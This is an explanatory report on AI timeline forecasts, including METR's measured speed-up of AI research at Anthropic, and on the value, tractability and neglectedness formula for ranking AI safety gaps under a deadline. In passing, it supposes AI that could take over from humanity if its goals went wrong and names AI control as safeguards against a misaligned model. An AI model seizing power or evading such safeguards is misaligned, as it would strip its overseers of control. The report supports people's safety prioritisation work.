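# Short AI timelines and the choice of neglected, tractable safety gaps

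## AI timelines, safety gaps and the current forecasts

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm. Its researchers and donors have limited money and labour, many unsolved problems and an unknown deadline. Some of the problems might take ten years to solve, and some forecasts leave little more than one year. So they have to choose which problems to work on first and which to drop. They usually choose by how much good a solution would do, how easily work would produce one and how few people are already trying.

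The deadline is the arrival of *transformative AI*, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. Writers use different thresholds for this. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes his as, for example, AI that could take over from humanity if its goals went wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Many others speak of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly a system that matches or beats people at most mental work. A person's *AI timeline* is their probability distribution over when such AI will arrive, and someone with *short timelines* gives a substantial probability to arrival within about two to five years.

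A *safety gap* is research, engineering, policy or preparation that would reduce the risk from advanced AI and that too few people are doing. If ten engineers are inspecting a dam and nobody is planning evacuation routes for the town below, the missing plan is a gap, and an eleventh inspector would not fill it. In AI, one gap is outsiders' knowledge of how fast the technology is advancing. Most of the research happens inside a few companies, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, concedes in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge the pace.

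*Automated AI research* means AI systems doing the research and engineering that improves AI, with little or no human labour. It matters to every forecast below because each improvement could then speed up the next. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

The meaning of "short timelines" has changed. Ord, citing an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, writes that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, short timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years, and long ones meant no sign of AGI in the next 30. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly come by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI and one of the better-known sceptics, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of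 remote work, about 20 years away, which was once the upper end of "short". Readers of older arguments about what to do "if timelines are short" should check which meaning the author had in mind.

### A distribution, and what a single year leaves out

Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of short timelines, publishes his full probability distribution. Ord reproduces the version current in March 2026, which forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The *mode*, or single most probable year, was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance that such AI would exist by then. The curve rises steeply to its peak and then falls over decades, so most of the probability lies after the peak. His *median*, the year by which arrival was as likely as not, was 2030. His *80 per cent interval*, which excludes the earliest and latest tenths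 of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

Ord divides the same probability curve by US presidential term. Kokotajlo's forecast gave 28 per cent to the current term, 35 per cent to the next, 13 per cent to the one after and 24 per cent to everything later. Even the next term, the most likely of these periods, would be the wrong guess about two times in three.

Confusing a forecast's mode with its median has already caused misunderstanding. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, AI systems automating AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Much of the press took the title for a prediction. In November 2025, the authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

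Ord's own curve has the same lopsided shape and is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years. He keeps it wide because well-informed people disagree and none of them can be sure their forecast is better than the rest, and because most of them have wide distributions themselves. He also suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar curves. Ord's distribution is consistent both with the claim that AI could transform the world within a few years and with the claim that 10 to 20 years is more likely.

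### The measured trends

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, maintains the most widely cited trend line. It tracks a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR previously estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's 2026 revision, describes growth closer to tenfold a year for models since 2024.

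Time horizons have become hard to measure for the strongest models. When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of 2025, it found a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. The upper end of the error range was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of test data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By May 2026 the strongest models had reached 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything beyond that. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raise a deeper problem: nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, and perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

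Capability indices combine many test scores into one number. The main public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps an internal version that includes models it has not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is based on that internal version. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying the company's performance data, computing budgets, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration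 to AI assistance, though humans still direct the research.

An acceleration of some size looks likely, but its exact size is much less certain than the headline figure of two suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to score. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the unreleased models rule out a single jump in spring 2026 with otherwise steady progress, which one could still argue for from the released models alone.

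Even so, a true doubling would imply a far greater speed-up of the researchers themselves. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the arithmetic. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted material. She treats AI capability as depending on training compute multiplied by improvements in software. If the two contributed equally to past growth and compute keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.

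Her next step concerns how software improves. Researchers need both their own labour and computing power for experiments, and Cotra gives the two equal weight in a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function. Output then rises with the square root of labour:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute is held fixed, speeding up progress by a factor of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated that it multiplied their productivity by around 12. Cotra finds the match striking but calls her figure very uncertain. Her caution is justified, because the equal weights on labour and compute are an assumption and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

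### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecast dates within a week of METR's publication. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They place that milestone at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (as thezvi) thinks that date is a little too early.

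Other forecasts are older or concern something else. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls the same panel of experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary on how to score AGI predictions, compares the institute's definition with those of other forecasters. Metaculus, a website that aggregates predictions from the public, had nearly 2,000 contributors on the question in early 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

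| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz (thezvi) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
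| Metaculus (TechBullion) | Early 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Ord (Forethought) | March 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel (Lee) | April–May 2026 | AI that beats top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 |

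The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. A company could replace its AI researchers years before machines could do 90% of the world's desk work at a tolerable price, so the first and last rows do not directly contradict each other. Some forecasts cannot be compared with others because they don't define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report* in October 2026 with the prediction "AGI 2027" but, as Lee complains, gave no definition that would let readers judge a year later whether he was right.

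Some of the remaining variation comes from when the forecasts were made. The bottom three rows all predate METR's findings at Anthropic, which changed people's forecasts considerably. In March, Kokotajlo gave expert-level AI a 27 per cent chance by 2028. Eight months later, he and his colleagues gave a nearly identical milestone a 35 to 65 per cent chance before the start of 2028.

The group used several methods to reach its forecast. Extending the recent trend in *research taste*, roughly the skill of choosing good experiments, gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026, has a median of February 2027. These methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.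 Before METR published, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 per cent chance. The authors also say they posted the update in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

Their dates had shifted before. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Yet that February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated that real progress was at about 65 per cent of their scenario's pace, which they raised to about 75 per cent in July. In November they judged the speed-up from AI to be five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier grades covered a range of quantitative predictions and the later one a single quantity, so both can be accurate, but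 a reader who saw only one of them would get the wrong impression.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less so. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. This is a reason not to rely on the panel's forecast of 2050, at least for the next few years, though 18 months of results are weak evidence about forecasts that span decades. Forecasters with early timelines also still allow for a much later arrival. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who rules out superintelligence in 2027 is making a clear mistake, but he would be surprised, not shocked, if 2028 ended without anything close to a superhuman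 AI researcher.

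## How value, tractability and neglectedness combine

Donors and researchers need a way to compare safety gaps, whichever forecast they believe. Most use *value*, *tractability* (how much of the gap closes for a given proportional increase in effort) and *neglectedness*. Some writers call these importance or scale, solvability, and uncrowdedness. The criteria came from charity research, where they were used to choose between causes such as malaria and criminal justice reform.

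### From a checklist to a definition

The criteria go back to GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose project for choosing causes, GiveWell Labs, became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Strategic cause selection*, which first appeared on GiveWell's blog around 2012, lists what to look for in a cause. There should be a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be. Businesses, voters and local donors should have little reason to close it, and few other strong philanthropists should be working on it. But the last item on the list is that if strong funders in a field keep getting excellent results, that is some reason to think the field has room for more.

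80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, used a shorter list in *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (2013). It recommended causes that were important, tractable and uncrowded, terms it took from GiveWell Labs. It explained crowdedness with malaria nets. The first nets go to the places with the most malaria, later ones go to places with less, and once nearly everyone has a net, another one does almost nothing. "Tractable" meant that there were definite interventions backed by strong evidence, such as trial data or a record of success.

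The 2013 version of the framework was a checklist. 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* scored research into long-run priorities, for example, 5 for importance, 4 for tractability and 5 for uncrowdedness. The 2013 definitions don't specify how many points of importance would make up for a lost point of tractability.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived a formula for the benefit of research per dollar in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014). The formula turned out to resemble the checklist. In a talk two years later, Cotton-Barratt (2016) wrote the three factors as a product and defined each one exactly. 80,000 Hours then redefined solvability as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* credits this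 change partly to his work.

The new definition is important for AI safety because nobody can run a trial on systems that do not exist yet. Under the 2013 wording, most speculative research would have scored badly. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* treats a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem as equal to the certainty of solving a tenth of it, so speculative research can compete with proven methods.

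### The formula

A donor wants to know how much good one extra dollar would do in a particular gap. Hardly anyone can estimate that directly, so the formula splits it into three easier estimates:

good done per extra dollar =
(good done ÷ share of the problem solved)
× (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources)
× (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Value is the good done per share of the problem solved, tractability is the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources, and neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources per extra dollar. When the three are multiplied, the share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in resources cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar.

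The same thing in calculus, with V for good done, S for the share solved and R for the resources already in the field, is:

dV/dR = (dV/dS) × (R × dS/dR) × (1/R)

The last term shows why neglectedness is one divided by current resources. An extra $100,000 is a 10 per cent increase for a field that spends $1 million a year, but a 0.1 per cent increase for one that spends $100 million.

Because everything cancels, the equation holds for any gap, and only the estimates used in it can be wrong. Cotton-Barratt concedes that the step is mathematically trivial but argues that the three pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. Oehlsen (2024), then managing director at Open Philanthropy, takes a similar view in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*. She treats the criteria as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness where a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone.

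Because the factors multiply, a very low score on one can make a gap a poor choice even if it scores well on the other two. Cotton-Barratt would not spend an hour helping a bee, even though the bee is easy to help and nobody else is doing it. He also would not try to build a perpetual motion machine, though one would be very valuable and almost nobody works on them.

### Why the next dollar usually does less

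The formula does not specify how fast progress slows as a field grows. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed that progress in fields made up of many separate problems grows with the logarithm of the resources invested.

He assumes that problems vary enormously in difficulty, by factors of ten, a hundred or a thousand, and that their benefits have little to do with how hard they are. If ten problems cost about $10,000 each to solve, ten cost $100,000 each and ten cost $1 million each, researchers who start with the easiest will spend $100,000 on the first ten, $1 million on the next ten and $10 million on the last ten. Each group does about as much good as the one before. Every tenfold increase in spending therefore buys roughly the same amount of progress as the previous one, and the same is true of doublings.

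In symbols, S = k ln R + c, where k and c are constants. Differentiating gives dS/dR = k/R, so the tractability term, R × dS/dR, is just k. It stays the same however large the field becomes. If W is the value of solving the whole problem, the good done by an extra dollar is

dV/dR = W × k / R

Neglectedness has its full effect in the special case where doubling a gap's resources halves the good done by the next dollar. If two gaps have the same W and k but one gets ten times as much money, an extra dollar does ten times as much good in the one with less.

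Real researchers do not know in advance which problems are easiest. In a companion essay on the theory, Cotton-Barratt also considers a field whose researchers know everything about their problems and start with the best value, and one whose researchers know nothing and work on every problem at once. The first still gives roughly logarithmic returns over a middle range. For the second, he built a spreadsheet model with 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. Under the logarithmic rule, the next unit of resources should do one fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200, but in the model it did about a quarter as much. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the return on the next unit should fall by a factor of 2, but it fell by a factor of only 1.4. He suspects that the model exaggerates the difference, because it runs out of problems and real fields tend to find new ones.

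The evidence for logarithmic returns is suggestive. If returns are logarithmic and resources grow exponentially, progress should be steady over time. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found this pattern in 1978 when he compared first-rate scientific discoveries with the resources going into science. New drug approvals in the United States have also stayed roughly constant while investment has grown exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt says it is unclear how much of this is because companies had already found the easy drugs. He calls the rule a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a good first approximation.

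He expects the logarithmic rule to fail at the start and end of a field's development, and many AI safety gaps are near the start. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields and with its square root in young ones, though nobody knows how well a count of contributors measures progress. If returns follow a square root, an extra dollar achieves about a third as much in a field with ten times the resources, compared with a tenth as much under the logarithmic rule. Neglectedness would then still be an advantage, but a much smaller one.

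A gap may also be one big problem that somebody either solves or doesn't. Logarithmic returns can still describe the *expected* progress if the difficulty is unknown. Suppose the cost of a solution lies somewhere between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. Each tenfold increase in spending within that range, such as from $1 million to $10 million, then raises the probability of a solution by about 33 percentage points, and each doubling raises it by about 10.

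### Two gaps compared

Suppose solving gap A would be worth 100 units of good and solving gap B 40. Gap A receives $50 million a year and gap B $5 million. For each gap, a 1 per cent increase in resources solves 0.05 per cent of the problem. A donor has $100,000 to give.

| | Gap A | Gap B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving all of it | 100 units | 40 units |
| Current spending per year | $50 million | $5 million |
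| Share solved by 1% more resources | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $100,000 as a proportion of current spending | 0.2% | 2% |
| Share solved by the extra $100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Good done by the extra $100,000 | 0.01 units | 0.04 units |

A grant to gap B would do four times as much good as the same grant to gap A. Solving A would be worth two and a half times as much as solving B, but the grant would be a proportional increase in funding ten times as large for B.

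B's lead shrinks as its funding grows. If returns are logarithmic, an extra $15 million a year would take B from $5 million to $20 million and solve about 7 per cent of it, worth 2.8 units. The same sum would yield 1.3 units in A, so B's advantage for a donor of that size is only about two to one. Once B has $20 million a year, the next dollar does equal good in either gap, and a sensible donor would split further money between A and B in the ratio of 100 to 40.

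Oehlsen describes the same aim in Open Philanthropy's global health work, where money should keep moving to the area with the higher marginal return until the returns are equal. Two people can also disagree about which gap has priority and both be right, if they mean different things by "priority". Cotton-Barratt separates *absolute priority*, how much the world should spend on something in total, from *marginal priority*, where the next bit of effort should go. Gap A has the higher absolute priority and gap B the higher marginal priority.

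The estimates behind such a comparison are rarely good enough for a four-to-one ratio to settle it. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. On that scale, A scores 0.8 points higher than B for value and 2 points lower for neglectedness, which puts B ahead by 1.2. The organisation regards any difference of three points or less as closer to a tie, and is reasonably confident only when the difference is at least four points, or a hundredfold. By that standard, B's lead is too small for anyone to be sure that B is better.

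The ratio also depends on the assumption that doubling resources solves the same share of each gap, even though the gaps differ in size. Logarithmic returns would justify that assumption. If progress in both gaps instead followed the same square-root curve, B's lead would be about 1.3 to one.

People who contribute labour have a further reason to apply the formula with care. According to 80,000 Hours, the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. A researcher who would be outstanding in gap A and mediocre in gap B should probably work on A. Donors can follow the formula more closely, because a donation has much the same effect whoever gives it.

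### Objections to the framework

Some projects are useless below a minimum size. Suppose a gap receives $200,000 a year and the only useful response is a secure testing facility that costs $2 million. An extra $100,000 would appear to solve about 2 per cent of the problem on the figures used for A and B, but it would pay for only part of the facility. 80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm. It says returns might increase at very small scales but is unsure, because people also learn from early work whether a problem is worth pursuing. It expects increasing returns to be more common within single organisations than across whole problem areas.

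This is a fair reply for a field of many small projects, which the logarithmic argument describes, but it does not help with the testing facility. For the facility, the donor should compare the cost of the whole building with its benefit, and find out whether anyone else will pay the rest of the cost.

A gap may also be neglected because everyone who looked at it gave up. Ageing causes much of the world's ill health, yet few institutes work on its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. The tractability term should already account for this, since a hopeless gap should score close to zero.

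Tractability is the hardest of the three to judge, as both 80,000 Hours and Oehlsen acknowledge. Oehlsen adds that many causes fall in a middle range where she cannot tell them apart. Spending is much easier to look up. If an evaluator therefore gives every gap the same middling tractability, the ranking will depend heavily on neglectedness, and some gaps will rank near the top because better-informed people avoided them. In the worked example, B loses its entire lead if its true tractability is a quarter of A's.

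So it matters why a gap is neglected. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only when others have bad reasons for staying away. One such reason is that the people who would benefit, such as future generations, have no money or votes. In its 2013 framework, 80,000 Hours also noted that GiveWell had often found causes that looked uncrowded from outside but much less promising after a proper investigation.

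Another complaint is that the factors are not independent. Karnofsky (2014) made this point in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* while helping to develop the criteria at GiveWell. He argued that tractability depends partly on crowdedness, because a newcomer has more reason to expect to change things when existing efforts have more gaps. Importance also depends on tractability, because judging how much a victory would matter requires some idea of which victories are possible.

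The equation holds even when the factors are correlated, but evaluators can mistakenly count one fact twice. A guide to open problems in AI safety, co-written by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, rates each area with one to three dots per criterion. It gives three dots for neglectedness to power-averseness, which means getting AI systems to avoid gaining more power than they need, because only a handful of people work on it. Under tractability, the guide cites the lack of previous work again as a reason to expect easy progress, though it gives the area only two dots there because the underlying techniques are immature. Evaluators can avoid double counting by asking what a *doubling* of effort would achieve, since that question takes the small starting point into account.

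Dots and five-point scales raise a separate difficulty because they are not the quantities in the formula. Suppose a rater gives gap A 5 for value, 3 for tractability and 3 for neglectedness, and gives gap B 4, 3 and 4. Adding the scores gives 11 for both, so B's four-to-one advantage disappears. Multiplying them gives 45 and 48, so most of the advantage is still lost. The scale in the Hendrycks guide is coarser, because an area with a handful of researchers and an area with none both get three dots for neglectedness. Surveys that score safety gaps this way have the same weakness.

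The remedy is to score on a logarithmic scale, so that each point stands for a fixed multiple. 80,000 Hours can add its scores because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Its neglectedness table gives 10 points to a problem that receives $1 million a year, 8 to one that receives $10 million and 6 to one that receives $100 million. Rough ratings can still help with a first sort, and finer ones may be falsely precise. In 2014 Karnofsky thought his team could distinguish enormously important policy areas from reasonably important and relatively unimportant ones, but he had limited confidence even in that.

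Results also depend on how broadly people define a gap. Narrow problems can look better than broad ones, and 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could exploit this. Splitting a gap doesn't distort the results if its value and funding are split together. If gap A is split into ten equal parts, each is worth 10 units and receives $5 million, so an extra dollar does exactly as much good as before. But combining the value of the whole gap with the funding of only one part would exaggerate the good an extra dollar does tenfold.

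A count of current spending can make a problem look more neglected than it is, because much useful work happens under other names. General biomedical research, for example, has probably done more against ageing than the few institutes devoted to ageing. 80,000 Hours counts only deliberate effort when it scores neglectedness and accounts for other work under tractability, since doubling the deliberate effort will not achieve much if others are already doing most of the useful work by accident. It also assumes that at least $1 million is going to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

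### Effort that has yet to arrive

Current spending is often the wrong measure of neglectedness, even when it is counted accurately. If nobody funds a piece of research this year, somebody may well fund it in three years, in which case a donor who funds it now is bringing the result forward. Cotton-Barratt argues that the value of research now depends on how much further along the field would be at each later date because of it.

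With logarithmic returns, the correction can be large. Suppose other donors are about to raise spending on gap B from $5 million a year to $20 million. An extra $100,000 would then increase the budget by 0.5 per cent and produce 0.01 units of good, the same as in gap A. If they are about to raise it to $50 million, the extra $100,000 would produce 0.004 units, and A becomes the better choice. Giving before the other donors do still has some value because it speeds up the early work, but most of B's advantage came from a funding shortage that was about to end.

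Oehlsen therefore defines neglectedness to include the attention a problem is likely to receive if Open Philanthropy stays out. 80,000 Hours says it has no general solution and recommends thinking about where resources are heading. A rating can easily miss this. The guide that Hendrycks co-wrote gives its top mark for neglectedness to research on honest AI, meaning models that assert only what they hold to be true, but the same entry predicts that the neglect will probably fade soon because machine-learning researchers will find the idea easy to accept.

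Forecasts of future effort are guesses, and a donor who always assumes that someone else will step in may leave a gap unfilled. The formula contains no dates, but future money makes a gap less neglected only if it arrives early enough to be useful. Cotton-Barratt points out that if a challenge arrives next year, people who start work in five years cannot help with it.

### Looking for neglected approaches

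Some funders and researchers deliberately seek out neglected work. The company AE Studio has organised its AI alignment agenda around neglected approaches. Earlier, in 2014, the philanthropic organisation now called Coefficient Giving created a category of "green fields" for possible work on US policy. Its *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas* describes these as causes of at least moderate importance and potential tractability that had very little infrastructure in place.

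One argument for favoring neglected areas is that the first work in an area tends to have the most impact. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of the first book on superintelligence, which mattered much more than the 101st would. Early work also produces information. An untried approach could easily prove more tractable than people think, and a small test may be enough to find out.

Neglectedness is also comparatively easy to see. Karnofsky suggested concentrating on causes that stood out on one criterion and did at least as well as their peers on the others, because evaluators might be able to detect any one of the three most reliably. People judge tractability poorly, so this is a reasonable argument for using neglectedness to decide where to look first.

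Lead poisoning is a good example of such a search succeeding. Oehlsen estimates that philanthropists spend about 45 cents on it for every year of healthy life it destroys, around a hundredth of the figure for malaria and tuberculosis. Some remedies were cheap. In Bangladesh, researchers traced much of the poisoning to a pigment used to brighten turmeric. They tested samples and pressed suppliers to comply, the government fined offenders, and the share of contaminated turmeric fell from 47 per cent in 2019 to zero in 2021. However, this is a single success that a funder chose as an illustration, and doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. There is usually much less evidence that a neglected idea in AI alignment would work.

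Oehlsen warns against pursuing novelty for its own sake. Cotton-Barratt avoids the word "neglected" partly because people also use it to mean that an area *deserves* more resources, which is what the analysis is supposed to find out. He is also sceptical of trying many things and keeping whatever works best. If nearly all the value lies in a few exceptional opportunities, nobody can try enough things, or measure the results well enough, to rely on that method.

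A neglected problem also differs from a neglected approach to a popular problem. Work on lead poisoning keeps its value whatever happens in malaria research, but a neglected approach to alignment loses most of its value if a more popular approach succeeds. Suppose the popular approaches together have a 60 per cent chance of solving a problem, and a neglected one has an independent 5 per cent chance. Funding the neglected one raises the overall chance of success by only 2 percentage points, because it matters only in the 40 per cent of cases where the others fail. If the popular approaches had a 10 per cent chance, it would add 4.5 points. How much to spend on neglected approaches therefore depends heavily on how likely the popular ones are to fail, which a count of the people working on each does not measure.

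## Research that may not finish in time

The static formula gives a $100,000 grant 0.04 units of good in gap B and 0.01 in gap A, but it doesn't account for when the work would take effect. A project's *payoff delay* is the time from its start to its first effect on how people build or govern AI. If transformative AI arrives before that first effect, the project may achieve little or nothing.

### Adding the deadline

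The simplest correction is to multiply a project's marginal value by the probability that it pays off in time:

expected good per extra dollar = dV/dR × P(T > d)

Here T is the time until transformative AI arrives and d is the time until the research pays off. Suppose work on gap A pays off in one year and work on gap B in six.

| | Gap A | Gap B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by $100,000 if it is in time | 0.01 units | 0.04 units |
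| Payoff delay | 1 year | 6 years |
| Chance of being in time | 95% | 20% |
| Expected good | 0.0095 units | 0.008 units |

The order narrowly reverses. B leads again if its chance of finishing in time exceeds about 24 per cent, and nobody can forecast AI well enough to distinguish a 20 per cent chance from a 24 per cent one.

Shorter timelines also reduce A's chance of finishing in time, so B's chance has to be compared with A's. B does four times as much good as A if both finish in time, so it is the better choice whenever its chance is more than a quarter of A's. B's chance divided by A's is the probability that AI does not arrive in the five years after the first, given that it did not arrive in the first. If AI had the same chance of arriving each year, given that it had not already arrived, B would be the better choice unless that yearly chance was about one in four or higher.

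Some people with short timelines should therefore still fund B. In March 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 37 per cent chance that expert-level AI would arrive after January 2033. That was nearly seven years away, which is longer than B needs. In November 2026, his group forecast much earlier arrival dates, and a donor who accepts them may well prefer A.

Toby Ord has done a similar calculation for a book. He allows about five years to plan, write and publish it and for it to make a difference. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20 per cent, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have with no deadline. Someone who put that chance at 80 per cent would expect the book to keep only 20 per cent of its value. Their estimates of the book's value differ by a factor of four, even though they disagree greatly about AI. Ord notes that a person's best option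 is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time, even after allowing for AI.

The formula treats the delay as a fixed number, which makes it too strict. Suppose B is equally likely to take three years, with a 50 per cent chance of being in time, or nine years, with a 5 per cent chance. The average delay is still six years, but the average chance of being in time is 27.5 per cent, which puts B ahead again. A long project that might produce something useful early can be worth more than its average delay suggests.

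People can also understate the delay by counting only the time until publication. A safety technique has no effect on how companies build AI until one of them adopts it, and adoption may take longer than the research did.

### When work can start too early

The formula gives no reason to delay a project, but Ord described one, which he called nearsightedness, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that a different part of AI was more dangerous, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. They could have achieved more by waiting until they knew what work was needed.

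Ord weighed this against four reasons for starting early. People heading in the wrong direction lose less if they change course sooner. People who build skills and improve their organisations early benefit for longer. Early work can also produce more labour later, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could well yield a hundred extra hours of work. Finally, some work must be done in sequence, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so extra workers cannot make up for a late start.

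He thought these effects could be so large that specific research done early might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction might have ten times the value. He based these figures on what he judged plausible, without a quantitative model. He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and the decades after that mainly on specific risks.

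That advice assumed plenty of time. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. He therefore expected most of the risk to be at least 25 to 35 years away.

With two to five years left, the case for building up resources first is much weaker. A movement that grows by 20 per cent a year becomes about 38 times as large in 20 years, but only 1.4 times as large in two. Nearsightedness is also a smaller problem, because the systems that need to be safe will probably resemble the ones researchers can already study. Both changes favour direct work, as does Ord's schedule, in which the decade of preparation ended in 2024.

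Serial work, whose stages must be done in order, becomes harder to judge when timelines are short. A project with four year-long stages can't finish within two years, but it could meet a five-year deadline if it started soon. Ord was less certain of this factor than of the others. The business examples he knew suggested that such work needed a head start of at most a couple of years.

He also allowed for some early research on specific problems, because it could show whether a risk was credible and help win over academics. A reader of the essay added that a movement attracts researchers by doing interesting research, and that only discussing research draws people who like discussion. Another reader argued that if the amount of safety work is growing, people who start early can do a larger fraction of the total. Someone replied anonymously that early researchers who take the easy results leave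 fewer for everyone else, which should cancel any advantage unless early progress draws more people into the field.

### Leaving the rest to AI researchers

So far, this report has assumed that B's research has no value if AI arrives first. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 forum post, disputes this. It argues that early AI systems that do research could take over work that people had begun. With a half-finished research programme, people could ask the AI for something specific and rely less on its judgement about what to study. Even research that people could not complete for decades might then be worth starting.

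The post applies this mainly to *agent foundations*, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. It contrasts that field with interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and AI control (the design of safeguards meant to work even against a misaligned model), both of which have a better chance of being useful soon without any handover.

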